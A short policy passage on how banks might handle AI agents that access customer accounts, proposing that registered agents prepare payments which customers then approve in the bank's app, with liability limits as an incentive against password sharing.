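The arguments for blocking are strongest against agents that use a shared password to make payments, and weak against identified agents that can only read. A middle option is for the agent to prepare a payment and the customer to approve it in the bank's app. Citi already requires customers who have its app to sign in with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN if prompted while setting up a wire transfer. Banks could extend such checks to payments prepared by registered agents, and in return accept the ordinary limits on customers' liability.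 Customers would then have a financial reason to stop sharing passwords, which the banks' warnings alone don't give them.
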